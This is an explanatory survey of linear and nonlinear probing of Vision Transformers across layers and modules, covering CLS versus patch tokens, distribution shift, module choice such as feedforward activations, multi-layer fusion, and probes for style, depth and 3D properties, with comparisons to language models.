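# Probing Vision Transformers Layer by Layer: What Is Known, and Why the Work Trails That on Language Models

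## Vision Transformers, probes and what a probe can show

A Vision Transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes the words of a sentence. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) to find out what information can be read from them. If a probe can use the activations at the sixth layer to classify whether a picture shows a dog, that layer contains information about dogs in a form the probe can use. Researchers have used probes on ViTs to look for object classes, depth, colour, which patches belong to one object, and abstract relations such as "same" and "different". The interpretation of their results depends on where in the network the probe is applied and what kind of classifier it is.

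### One image through the network

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) presents the ViT, a nearly unaltered copy of the Transformer that language researchers were already using. The smallest version in the paper, ViT-Base, has 12 layers and 86 million parameters. With patches 16 pixels wide, it is called ViT-B/16.

Take a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The number of patches is N = HW/P², where H and W are the height and width of the image and P is the side of a patch. Here that gives 196 patches, in a grid of 14 by 14. Each patch holds 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values apiece, or 768 numbers. The network multiplies these by a learned matrix and gets a new vector, the patch token, which in ViT-Base also happens to have 768 numbers. (ViT-Large uses 1,024.)

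The network adds a CLS token, short for "classification", to the 196 patch tokens. It starts as the same learned vector for every image and gathers information about the whole image as it passes through the layers. Each token also receives a learned position vector, because nothing else would distinguish a patch of sky at the top left from an identical patch at the bottom right. At the start of training, these position vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn which patches are neighbours.

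The result is 197 tokens of 768 values each, or 151,296 numbers, slightly more than the 150,528 in the photograph. Each layer takes in 197 vectors and outputs 197 vectors of the same size.

A layer, in the sense of one full Transformer unit, works in two steps. Write z for the tokens that enter it:

z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

LN stands for layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and spread. Attention is the only operation that moves information between tokens. For each token, the network computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" from every token in the image. The better the match, the more of the matching token's content the network adds to the first token. ViT-Base does this in 12 parallel "heads" of 64 numbers each. The MLP, or feedforward network, then processes each token separately. It expands the vector from 768 numbers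 to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 768. Each of these operations is a module, and a researcher can attach a probe to its output.

Both equations add something new to an old value. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this idea for language models. Attention and the feedforward network read from the stream and add their results to it, so what one layer writes stays available to later layers unless something cancels it.

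In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) studied how much of a ViT's content travels along this stream. They compared the length of the vector that passes a module unchanged with the length of what the module adds. Relative to what the module added, the unchanged vector was much longer in ViTs than in a ResNet, a standard convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image. They also trained ViTs without the additive shortcut in one layer. Removing it from a middle layer lowered performance by 4% and left the activations before and after that layer with little similarity. Neighbouring layers of a normal ViT therefore share much of their content, so we should expect a probe to give similar readings on both.

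After the last layer, the classification head takes the CLS token alone, normalizes it and turns it into one score per class.

### CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their ViTs mainly on labelled images. Much of the probing work is on ViTs trained with three other methods, none of which uses class labels.

To train CLIP on images and their captions, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs and trained an image network and a text network together in batches of 32,768 pairs. Training pulls each image's vector toward the vector of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch.

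Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained *DINOv2* on images alone, using a set of 142 million. A "student" network learns to match a "teacher", whose weights are a slowly moving average of the student's past weights. The two networks' CLS tokens must agree on different crops of the same image. Where patches are masked in the student's input, the student's tokens must also match those the teacher computes from the same patches unmasked.

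A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hid 75% of the patches, ran the ViT on the remaining 49 of 196, and used a second, smaller network to rebuild the missing pixels. They discarded the second network after training.

These objectives affect what a simple classifier can read from a model's features. Oquab and colleagues trained linear classifiers on frozen features from DINOv2, CLIP and MAE to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 object classes. DINOv2 reached 86.3% accuracy and CLIP 84.3%, both with a ViT-Large, while MAE reached 76.6% with the larger ViT-Huge. MAE had been trained on less data than the other two, only ImageNet's 1.3 million images, so the gap may not be due to the objectives alone. Still, MAE would be expected to score lowest, because CLIP and DINOv2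 both train a single vector to summarize the image and MAE does not.

### The linear probe

The standard probe is the simplest classifier there is. Let h be an activation, for instance the 768 numbers of the CLS token after layer 6. The probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where W is a matrix with one row per class and b is a vector with one number per class. Each row of W gives a weighted sum of the activation's values, which is the score for that class, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. For 1,000 classes and 768 values, W and b together hold 769,000 adjustable numbers. Training changes only these, so as to raise the probability of the correct label. The ViT stays frozen. Since the fitting problem is convex, it has no inferior local optima in which the probe could get stuck.

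To follow a property through the network, a researcher runs labelled images through it, stores the activations after each layer, and trains a separate probe on each layer's activations. Testing each probe on held-out images gives a curve of accuracy over depth, with one point per layer. A 12-layer ViT gives 12 points, or 13 if the tokens entering the first layer are also probed. At that input point, a probe on the CLS token must score at chance, because the token is still the same for every image.

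Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, plotted probe error by depth for convolutional image classifiers. They compared their probes to thermometers measuring temperature at many places at once. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the probe's error was 99% on the input pixels, 88% after the third of the network's 16 residual units, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. The decline was almost perfectly steady, although training directly optimized only the final output.

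A class label can become easier to read with depth even though no layer can add information about the image that the previous layer lacked. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a raw dump of an image file's bytes. The dump contains more information, but a person could recognise the danger in time only from the photograph. A rising probe accuracy curve therefore reflects a change in how the network arranges information, while the amount of information stays level or falls.

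Alain and Bengio named the probe four years before the ViT existed, but others also had the idea. *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's (2021) critical review of the method, traces it in language research to two 2015 papers that trained classifiers on word vectors. It describes the proposal for vision as concurrent with early work on sentence representations. Probing then became one of the main ways to study language models. Vision researchers also use linear probes to rank pretraining methods, normally testing only ImageNet classes and only the last layer or last few, as in the comparison of DINOv2, CLIP and MAE above. He et al. noted that, to their knowledge, language researchers seldom benchmarked pretraining this way.

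### Choices behind a probe result

A probe's accuracy depends on the whole set-up, and changing only the choice of token can reverse a result. Raghu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an image's class from a single patch token, using ten labelled images per class. In a ViT trained to classify from its CLS token, probes on patch tokens from the higher layers did poorly. In a ViT trained to classify from the average of all its tokens, a probe on one patch token from the highest layer did about as well as a probe on all of them pooled together. The first ViT still has the class information in its CLS token, but someone who probed only patch tokens might conclude that the information had been lost.

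A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer and module it reads. A probe on the residual stream after layer 6 reads what all the layers so far have accumulated, while a probe on the output of layer 6's attention, before it is added to the stream, reads only what that module contributes. A probe can therefore have high accuracy on the residual stream and low accuracy on the attention output.

Training a probe for a property requires labelled images, and the probe can learn shortcuts from them. If most photographs of pedestrians also show a pavement, a probe for pedestrians may be detecting the pavement instead. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, addressed this by rendering street scenes in a driving simulator, in sets of images that were identical except for the property under study, such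 as whether a pedestrian was present or which way an object faced. The drawback is that the images are synthetic.

Finally, the probe itself can be a softmax classifier, a linear probe fitted by least squares (as in Raghu and colleagues), a small neural network, or a quadratic probe, which scores pairs of tokens. Even linear probes can be tuned. Oquab and colleagues tried 13 learning rates, features from either the last layer or the last four, and the CLS token with or without the averaged patch tokens. They reported the best of these 52 combinations on the validation set, which they describe as common practice. This is a reasonable way to rank models, but it does not show which layer or token holds the information.

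A probe's accuracy also needs a baseline. Alain and Bengio probed a small network for handwritten digits before training it and found that its random layers already cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Without that baseline, one might credit training with the whole improvement.

### What can be read and what the model uses

The probe is trained after the network's training has finished, and fitting it does not involve the network's own predictions. High probe accuracy therefore shows that the property can be read from the activation, but not that the network uses the property to produce its output. Belinkov counts this among the main limitations of the method.

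A probe might read information that a ViT classifier doesn't use, and in some cases this is clear from the design without an experiment. If the classifier's head takes only the CLS token, setting all the patch tokens that leave the last layer to zero wouldn't change its answer, even if a probe could read colour or depth from them very accurately.

Belinkov reviews mixed evidence on whether language models use the information that probes find in their activations. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a model's activations by repeatedly training linear probes and deleting the directions they relied on. Removing a property that probes had predicted accurately did not reliably make the model much worse at predicting words. Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which a property never varied, so it could not help with the task, and probes could still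 learn to predict it. By contrast, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe's gradients to adjust a language model's activations, and the model then did better on sentences that test subject-verb agreement, so in that case the probe had found something the model used. Only this kind of intervention, in which a researcher changes the activation and checks whether the output changes as predicted, can show whether a model uses what a probe finds.

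Theodoridis and colleagues found a related gap in vision-language models, which pass the output of a ViT to a language model that answers questions about the image. In some cases the model answered wrongly even though a probe could read the relevant fact from its activations. They call this "cognitive failure", and use "perceptual failure" for cases where the probe cannot read the fact either. Some gap is to be expected, since the probe is trained on exactly the distinction in question, while the model has to work from a question in words.

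Low accuracy is just as easy to misread, because the probe may have had the wrong form. For example, He and colleagues got 73.5% on ImageNet with a linear probe on a ViT-Large pretrained with MAE. Accuracy rose to 81.0% when they also trained the last layer and kept the other 23 frozen, and to 79.1% when they trained only the feedforward half of that layer. Fine-tuning the whole network gave 84.9%. MoCo v3, a rival pretraining method, had higher accuracy than MAE with a linear probe but lower accuracy when one or more layers were also trained. Ranking the two by linear probe alone would therefore have misled anyone who planned to fine-tune.

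The extra accuracy in these figures may not all come from information already in the frozen activations. One layer of a ViT-Large has over 12 million parameters, compared with about a million in the linear probe, and can learn a good deal on its own from ImageNet's labels. Every stronger probe raises this concern, and language researchers devised control tasks to measure it by testing how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels. A linear probe is less prone to the problem but misses more information. Theodoridis and colleagues acknowledge this limit, explaining that when they write that information is absent from part of a model, they mean only that it is not linearly encoded there.

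## Class labels read from successive layers and modules

Object class is the simplest property to probe for in a ViT, and the one on which researchers have compared layers in the most detail. Newer results show that the class is easiest to read from the last layer mainly when the test images resemble the pretraining images. For some years the usual answer was the last layer, without this qualification. The newer results also show that the choice of module inside a layer can matter as much as the choice of layer.

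### CLS tokens, patch tokens and ResNets

In 2021 Raghu and colleagues plotted probe accuracy by depth for two versions they had trained of ViT-B/32, a ViT-Base with patches 32 pixels wide. One version classifies from its CLS token, while the other has no CLS token and classifies from the average of its patch tokens. When they probed each version on the vector its own classifier uses, the two curves were very similar.

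The curves separated when they probed other vectors. In the CLS-trained ViT, a probe on the average of all tokens performed about as well as a probe on the CLS token until the last several layers, where it stopped improving. In the ViT trained on averages, a probe on a single patch token did very poorly in the early layers but about as well as a probe on the average in the last layer.

The lengths of the vectors suggest why. In the first half of a CLS-trained ViT, the layers change the patch tokens considerably but the CLS token little. In the second half, they rewrite the CLS token and add little to the patch tokens, so class information collects in the CLS token late. Testing whether the ViT uses the class information in an early CLS token requires interventions. Even in the last layer, an interior patch token was most similar to the image patch it started from, though this match was much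 weaker in the ViT trained on averages.

A ResNet also classifies from an average of the features across its final grid. Raghu and colleagues found that probes on single positions of a ResNet-50 did poorly in early layers and much better towards the end, as did probes on the ViT trained to classify from an average. The way a network classifies therefore explains a difference in probe results that could be mistaken for an effect of its architecture.

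When ViTs and ResNets were both pretrained on JFT-300M, Google's collection of 300 million labelled images, probes on the middle layers of the larger ViTs were much more accurate than probes on the middle layers of the ResNets. Early ResNet layers have fewer channels, which could put their probes at a disadvantage, so the researchers joined neighbouring positions into longer vectors, but this helped only slightly. Large ViTs pretrained on JFT-300M also had a 30-percentage-point advantage over the same ViTs pretrained on ImageNet alone, and much of this benefit already appeared in the middle layers.

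### The best layer depends on pretraining and task

*Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2023) compared six ViT-B/16 networks pretrained in different ways. One learned from class labels, and another was CLIP. DINO (the forerunner of DINOv2) and MoCo v3 learned by matching views of the same image, while MAE and BEiT learned by reconstructing hidden patches.

The researchers trained no probes. To classify an ImageNet photograph, they found the 20 labelled photographs whose CLS tokens were nearest to its own. They also used CLS tokens to retrieve pictures of the same Oxford landmark. They used patch tokens for two local tasks, following an object's outline through a video and finding the matching point on a second object of the same kind. The table gives the best of the 12 layers for each task.

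| Pretraining | ImageNet class | Landmark retrieval | Video outline | Matching points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 12 | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| CLIP | 12 | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| DINO | 12 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| MoCo v3 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| MAE | 12 | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| BEiT | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

The last layer was best for ImageNet classes in five of the six networks. BEiT is the exception, possibly because it reconstructs missing patches inside the ViT itself, whereas MAE leaves reconstruction to a second network. BEiT's last layers therefore work on the missing patches, and the class is easier to read from earlier layers. No network did best at its last layer for matching points.

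A linear probe can learn to ignore directions of the vector that are unrelated to the class, but nearest-neighbour comparison uses every direction without learned weights. The best layer for one method may therefore not be the best for the other. The two networks trained by reconstruction, MAE and BEiT, have no training objective specific to their CLS tokens. They had the lowest nearest-neighbour accuracy, at 45% and 27% respectively, against 84% for the network trained on labels.

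### The dispute over the last layer

Walmer and colleagues tested classification only on ImageNet, and that choice later became the main issue in a disagreement about linear probes. *Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the disagreement arose. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean and colleagues (2025) had found that the middle layers of language models gave better features than the last, but that in most vision models accuracy rose through the last layer. The one exception was AIM, which learns autoregressively, predicting an image's patches in sequence as a language model predicts words. Skean and colleagues concluded that autoregressive training made the middle layers better than the last.

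Two other 2025 papers do not fit that conclusion. *Perception Encoder*, by Bolya and colleagues, found the best features in the middle layers of contrastive vision models, the family that includes CLIP. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, by Uselis and Oh, found a similar pattern in ViTs, particularly on images unlike the training data.

Odonnat and colleagues noticed that Skean and colleagues had run their vision experiments only on ImageNet, which was part of the models' pretraining data. To test less familiar images, Odonnat's team took a ViT-Base pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the larger dataset from which the usual ImageNet is drawn, and probed the CLS token after each layer on 11 other datasets. They then fine-tuned the whole network on each dataset and probed it again.

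They had no direct measure of how far each dataset lies from the pretraining data, so they used accuracy after fine-tuning and took lower accuracy to mean a larger shift. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, November 2026), a larger follow-up, reports this accuracy for four of the datasets: 99.2% on Flowers102 (photographs of flowers), 99.0% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), 97.2% on CIFAR-10 with the contrast altered and 89.6% on CIFAR-10 with speckle noise.

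Before fine-tuning, the last layer did well on Flowers102. On the datasets further down this list, probe accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then fell, and this pattern grew more pronounced with each dataset. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose through to the last layer on all four datasets.

This is good evidence against the autoregressive explanation, at least as the only one, since the ViT was trained on class labels. It is weaker evidence for the paper's claim that a shift in the data is the "primary cause". Fine-tuning makes the images familiar, but it also trains the last layer to separate the same classes that the probe has to separate, and that training could produce a rising curve on its own. Noise is also an imperfect stand-in for shift, because heavy noise destroys information and would lower accuracy even in a network trained only on noisy images.

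### Eight places to probe in one layer

All the results so far come from the output of whole layers. In the same March paper, Odonnat and colleagues also probed inside them. With z for the token entering a layer, as before, the layer computes eight things in turn:

n₁ = LN₁(z)

a = Attention(n₁)

z′ = z + a

n₂ = LN₂(z′)

u = W₁n₂ + b₁

v = GELU(u)

f = W₂v + b₂

z″ = z′ + f

The first normalization gives n₁ and the second gives n₂. Inside the feedforward network, u is the expanded vector of 3,072 numbers, v is the feedforward activation and f is the output at the original width. GELU, the nonlinear function, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The last line gives the residual stream after the layer, where researchers normally attach the probe.

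For each module and dataset, the paper gives the accuracy (in percent) at whichever layer was best. These are four of the eight modules on eight of the 11 datasets:

| Dataset | Second normalization (n₂) | Feedforward activation (v) | Feedforward output (f) | Residual stream (z″) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 96.6 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 96.6 |
| Pets | 89.5 | 83.5 | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.2 | 85.3 | 90.0 | 92.1 |
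| CIFAR-100 | 70.0 | 69.8 | 60.9 | 69.6 |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 79.1 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 78.0 |
| CIFAR-10, motion blur | 67.8 | 71.2 | 60.9 | 67.8 |
| CIFAR-10, speckle noise | 60.0 | 63.4 | 58.0 | 59.8 |
| Sketch | 33.1 | 34.9 | 28.5 | 33.0 |

The activation gave the highest accuracy on seven of the 11 datasets, all of them corrupted photographs or drawings. On ordinary photographs it was sometimes the worst module, and on CIFAR-10 it was seven points below the residual stream. The feedforward output had the lowest accuracy on eight of the 11 datasets. (The paper's text gives 10 of 12, which does not match its table.) The second normalization was always close to the residual stream in accuracy and usually slightly above it, so Odonnat and colleagues recommend it as the safer choice when it is unclear how unfamiliar the images are. On strongly shifted data, the activation's accuracy was highest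 in the middle of the network and fell sharply in the last layers.

They suggest that the feedforward network's wider space helps separate features, which the second matrix then squeezes together again. Since f is a weighted sum of the numbers in v, any linear probe on f has an equivalent on v, but the reverse is not true. In principle, a probe on v can therefore always do at least as well. Where it does worse, as on Flowers102 and CIFAR-10, the cause must lie in fitting the probe, which has four times as many weights to learn.

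### The November study: 15 vision models

The March paper uses one ViT with 86 million parameters. In November, Odonnat and colleagues extended the comparison to 15 vision models and nine language models. They ran more than 144,000 probe evaluations, nearly 90,000 on the vision models and over 54,000 on the language models. For the vision models, which have 340 layers in total, they probed eight modules per layer on 18 datasets plus 15 corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test set.

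The vision models have 22 million to 7 billion parameters and belong to four families: ViTs trained on labels, DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, and AIMv2, a successor to AIM. This time the probes read the average of the patch tokens and not the CLS token, which AIMv2 lacks.

The baseline is a probe on the residual stream after the last layer. For layer ℓ and module m, the gain is

g(ℓ, m) = acc(ℓ, m) − acc(last layer, residual stream)

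where acc is accuracy on the test images. The study then takes three maxima:

G_layer = the largest g(ℓ, residual stream) over all layers ℓ

G_module = the largest g(last layer, m) over all modules m

G_joint = the largest g(ℓ, m) over all layers and modules together

None of the three gains can be negative, because the baseline is one of the candidates. The joint gain can't be smaller than either of the other two. For example, the ViT-Large version of DINOv2 had a baseline of 59.6% on Quickdraw, a set of rough line drawings in 345 classes. The activation at the last layer gave 63.0%. The best of all 192 combinations of layer and module gave 68.0%, a joint gain of 8.4 points.

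Gains from changing both the layer and the module reached about 10 points across the 270 pairs of model and dataset. Changing only the module generally produced larger gains than changing only the layer, which is a problem for earlier work that compared layers but not the modules inside them. The activation was part of the best combination in 64.8% of pairs. The second normalization came next at 9.3%, and the residual stream was at 5.9%.

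The best layer for the activation was usually in the second half of the network, and most often it was the last. Odonnat and colleagues therefore tested always probing the activation at the last layer, with no search. This beat the baseline in 63.7% of pairs and recovered on average 41.9% of the joint gain. Among the four models with about 307 million parameters, one per family, it added 2.3 points for the ViT trained on labels, 1.3 for DINOv2, 0.7 for AIMv2 and 0.4 for DINOv3.

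The recipe can also fail badly. On the ViT-Base trained on labels, it lowered average accuracy from 61.8% to 55.2%, though the best combinations averaged 65.2%. This is consistent with the sharp drop in the last layers that the March paper found in a network of the same kind. The recipe also lowered accuracy by about a percentage point on the smallest and largest DINOv3 models.

To check whether the activation does best only because it is wider and gives the probe more numbers to work with, Odonnat and colleagues also probed u, which has the same width but comes before the nonlinear function. It did slightly worse than the baseline in all four families. However, u is a linear function of n₂, so its 4,096 numbers in a ViT-Large vary in at most 1,024 independent directions, and a linear probe can compute nothing from them that it could not compute from n₂. The result therefore shows that the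 nonlinear function matters, but not that the trained weights do. A stricter control would pass n₂ through a random matrix of the same size and then through the same nonlinear function.

### Unfamiliar images

The November study also returned to distribution shift. It defines a dataset's difficulty as the baseline's average error across the 15 models. Joint gains rose with difficulty (rank correlation 0.87). They were close to zero on Flowers102 but several points on Quickdraw and RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells.

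Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a baseline of 99.6% cannot rise by several points. The pattern is much less clear when gains are measured as the share of errors removed. For the large DINOv2, the best combination removed about 38% of the errors on the easy satellite images of EuroSAT and about 8% on the hard Infograph set.

The controlled experiment is more convincing. Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on images with five kinds of corruption at three levels of severity. As the corruption grew, the joint gain grew and the best layer moved earlier. The gain could have grown only because accuracy started lower and had more room to improve, but that can't explain why the best layer moved earlier.

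Gains were smaller in families that had processed more image tokens in pretraining. The best combination removed 15.7% of errors for ViTs trained on labels, which had processed the fewest, and 7.6% for DINOv3, which had processed the most. A model with more pretraining is more likely to have been trained on similar images. But the families also differ in architecture, objective and data quality, and the study describes these findings as observational, not causal, which is more cautious than the March paper's position.

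AIMv2 also tests Skean and colleagues' explanation, though not cleanly. If autoregressive training made middle layers better, this family should have gained the most from a search, but its joint gain at 307 million parameters averaged 1.8 points, against 4.4 for the ViT trained on labels. However, AIMv2 has a separate decoder to predict patches and words, so the last layers of its ViT, like MAE's but unlike BEiT's, may not have to do the prediction work that would otherwise push class information back towards the middle.

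### Why the language recipe is steadier

The nine language models were Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The probes classified texts in 31 languages on 24 tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news story or the sentiment of a review. The best module was the second normalization in eight of the nine models. The exception was Gemma 3 4B, where u, a linear function of that normalization, was best.

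The fixed recipe for language, probing the second normalization at 60% of the network's depth, improved every model's average accuracy by 2.0 to 3.5 points. Probing the residual stream at the same depth changed it by −1.1 to +1.3 points, so most of the benefit came from the choice of module. The table shows how much of the joint gain each strategy recovered.

| Strategy | Vision | Language |
|---|---|---|
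| Residual stream at its best layer | 31.9% | 39.3% |
| Fixed recipe | 41.9% | 86.0% |
| The recipe's module at its best layer | 78.1% | 99.8% |

One reason for the gap is that the best depth varies less in language models. For the second normalization, it lay between 50% and 70% in all nine models, so a fixed setting of 60% is within 10 percentage points of the best depth for each. In vision models, the best depth changes with the dataset, and the best layers for drawings or noisy images are earlier than those for ordinary photographs.

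Another reason is that the study scored the two recipes differently. For vision, it picked a new best combination for every pair of model and dataset, 270 in all. For language, it picked one combination per model, based on the average of the 24 tasks. A fixed recipe can more easily match one combination chosen for the average than the best combination for each task, and averaging hides the tasks on which the recipe lowers performance. On Korean sarcasm, for instance, the language recipe lost 2.7 points on average across the models. The 42% and the 86% are therefore not directly comparable. A fairer comparison is how often each recipe beat the baseline on a single task with a single model, which was 77.8% of cases in language and 63.7% in vision, a much smaller gap.

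The researchers also chose all the "best" combinations by their accuracy on the test data, which someone with a new dataset cannot do. The study acknowledges this by calling them oracles. The highest of 192 scores tends to be partly due to luck. Three of the vision datasets have only 2,000 test images, so at 80% accuracy the standard error of one score is about 0.9 points. Scores on the same images tend to rise and fall together, which makes the bias smaller than it would be for independent scores, but a joint gain of one point on such a dataset still means little. The two fixed recipes are less prone to this bias because each is a single choice applied to many cases. But the researchers settled on them after seeing the same results, so their value is uncertain until they are tried on new models and tasks.

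### Combining all the layers

If the best layer varies from task to task, a probe could learn which layers to use. Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026) built such a probe in *Beyond the Final Layer*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 as *Attentive Multi-Layer Fusion for Vision Transformers*. The figures here are from the preprint.

The method takes two vectors from each layer, the CLS token and the average of the patch tokens, so a 12-layer ViT gives 24 vectors. The probe compares a learned query with a key computed from each vector, uses a softmax to turn the scores into weights, and takes a weighted sum of the vectors. Several attention heads do this in parallel, and a linear classifier then predicts the class from the result. The ViT stays frozen, but the probe is no longer linear and has more parameters to train.

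Ciernik and colleagues tested nine models, in small, base and large versions of CLIP, DINOv2 and ViTs trained on labels. Over 20 datasets, fusion beat a linear probe on the last layer's CLS token by 5.54 points on average. The gains were very uneven:

| Dataset | CLS token of the last layer, linear probe | Gain from fusing all layers | Gain from attention over all last-layer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
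| STL-10 (everyday objects) | 99.3% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pets | 94.0% | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| ImageNet | 81.4% | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 93.9% | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| FER2013 (facial expressions) | 59.1% | 10.1 | 7.7 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 71.5% | 13.5 | 18.0 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 56.1% | 27.3 | 30.3 |

The earlier layers do contribute to the gain, though some of it might come from the stronger probe. In the preprint, the same attentive probe gained only 1.8 points on average over the 20 datasets when it used just the CLS token and average patch token of the last layer.

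The right-hand column shows results for a probe that attends to every token of the last layer separately and uses no earlier layers. Its average gain across the 20 datasets was 5.3 points, almost the same as for fusion, and it beat fusion on house numbers, traffic signs, cars and aircraft. On those tasks, much of the information missing from the CLS token is still present in the last layer, spread over the patch tokens. A weak result from the last layer's CLS token therefore doesn't mean that the later layers have discarded the information. Fusion was the more reliable method, with the best average rank and gains that varied less between datasets.

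The learned weights are consistent with the findings on unfamiliar images. The probe put most weight on the last layers for CIFAR and Pets, but more on the middle layers, especially their averaged patch tokens, for satellite images and facial expressions. These weights show how this probe combines the vectors, not how much accuracy would fall without a given layer.

### What class labels leave out

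A probe's accuracy on class labels does not show which features it relies on. A probe for pedestrians, for example, may rely on the pavement. Two layers can also reach the same accuracy with different content. Ciernik and colleagues found that on some datasets middle layers alone did about as well as the last layers, although their representations were dissimilar.

A layer with low accuracy on class labels may still hold other useful information. In Raghu and colleagues' CLS-trained ViT, the late patch tokens did badly on class labels but still closely matched their own positions in the image, which is useful for locating objects. The networks that Walmer and colleagues compared were best at matching points in layers where most of the networks had not yet reached their best class accuracy. Applying a model's own classifier to its earlier layers requires no trained probe, but it has the same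 limitation because it also gives only a class.

Object labels also leave out how the parts of a scene are combined. A picture of a red cube and a blue sphere has the same object labels as a picture of a blue cube and a red sphere. A probe could identify both objects correctly in both pictures, at every layer, even if the network did not encode which one was red.

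## Depth, style, number and other properties beyond the class label

Researchers have also probed ViTs for artistic style, depth, shadows, motion and number. The order in which these properties become readable varies. Colours and textures are prominent in early layers, and most properties of a three-dimensional scene are easiest to read in the middle or later layers, but the best layer changes with the pretraining method. It can also change with the method used to read the property, because a property that seems absent from a vector under one method may be easy to read from the same vector with another.

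### Artistic style: under 1% or 88%

*Probing vision transformers across abstraction and style*, a set of research notes from the University of Toronto, examines artistic style in five ViT-Base networks: CLIP, MAE, DINOv3, BEiT3 (a later relative of BEiT) and one trained on class labels. The researchers used a style-transfer network to redraw 1,000 photographs of objects in the styles of 1,000 paintings, producing a million images in which object and style vary independently.

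The researchers took an image's CLS token from a late layer, found the image with the most similar CLS token, and checked whether the two images shared a style. The styles matched less than 1% of the time in all five networks. The researchers then trained a linear map that turns the 768 numbers of the CLS token into 256, and repeated the search on the outputs. This time, the styles matched about 88% of the time.

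Both results can be true because the two searches weigh the same numbers differently. For two tokens h₁ and h₂ scaled to length 1, the plain search compares h₁ᵀh₂, in which large differences between tokens swamp small ones. With the map W, the search compares

(Wh₁)ᵀ(Wh₂) = h₁ᵀ(WᵀW)h₂

after rescaling the outputs to length 1. Training chooses W so that directions related to style count for more and the others for less.

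Suppose a token had only four numbers, two for the object and two for the style, with the object numbers ten times as large. A cat in the style of Van Gogh is (10, 0, 1, 0), the same cat in the style of Munch is (10, 0, 0, 1), and a dog in the style of Van Gogh is (0, 10, 1, 0). Let W keep only the last two numbers.

| Compared with the Van Gogh cat | Similarity of the tokens | Similarity after the map |
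|---|---|---|
| Munch cat | 0.99 | 0 |
| Van Gogh dog | 0.01 | 1 |

Applying the map changes the search result from the cat in the wrong style to the dog in the right one. The map removed the larger numbers that had hidden the style information, and added no information about style itself.

The real map doesn't remove the object completely. When it returned an image in the wrong style, that image often showed the same class of object, and this became more common in later layers. According to the companion notes, *Zero-shot style transfer and content/style probing*, one test held out 20% of the photographs in each category and another held out 20% of the styles. But a style-transfer network made all the images by adjusting the mean and spread of another network's features, and such a regular change may be easier to detect than the style of real paintings.

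### Depth and surface orientation

El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, probed for depth (the distance from the camera to each pixel) and for the direction each surface faces. They saw no reason to expect a network to encode such properties linearly or in a single layer, so they trained a nonlinear, convolutional probe on several layers at once (layers 6, 9 and 12 of a 12-layer ViT). Their results can be used to compare pretraining methods but cannot show which layer is best.

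The table gives the percentage of pixels whose predicted depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, or whose predicted surface direction was within 11.25 degrees of the true one. All five networks are ViT-Base.

| Pretraining | Depth, indoor scenes | Depth, single objects | Surface direction, indoor scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 93.4 | 68.8 | 62.0 |
| Class labels (DeiT III) | 86.9 | 59.7 | 39.6 |
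| DINO | 80.4 | 56.6 | 49.1 |
| MAE | 67.9 | 36.3 | 44.6 |
| CLIP | 52.1 | 25.0 | 28.9 |

This is not the ranking that class labels give: there CLIP came close to DINOv2, but here it is last.

Training on captions does not fully explain CLIP's low scores. El Banani and colleagues also tested a convolutional network trained in the same way on a public set of captioned images. Its depth accuracy in indoor scenes was 78.1%, against 52.5% for a ViT trained on the same set. DINOv2 may have had an advantage in the indoor scenes, because its developers used the dataset containing them to help select its training images, but it also led on single objects. The table covers only networks from 2023 or earlier.

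### Shadows, supports and materials

Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, asked yes-or-no questions about two regions of a photograph, such as whether a shadow belongs to an object or whether a table supports the paper. They averaged the features in each region to get vectors v_A and v_B, and trained a linear classifier on v_A − v_B, or on its absolute value if the order of the regions did not matter. For each question they trained on 400 images and used another 100 to choose the layer.

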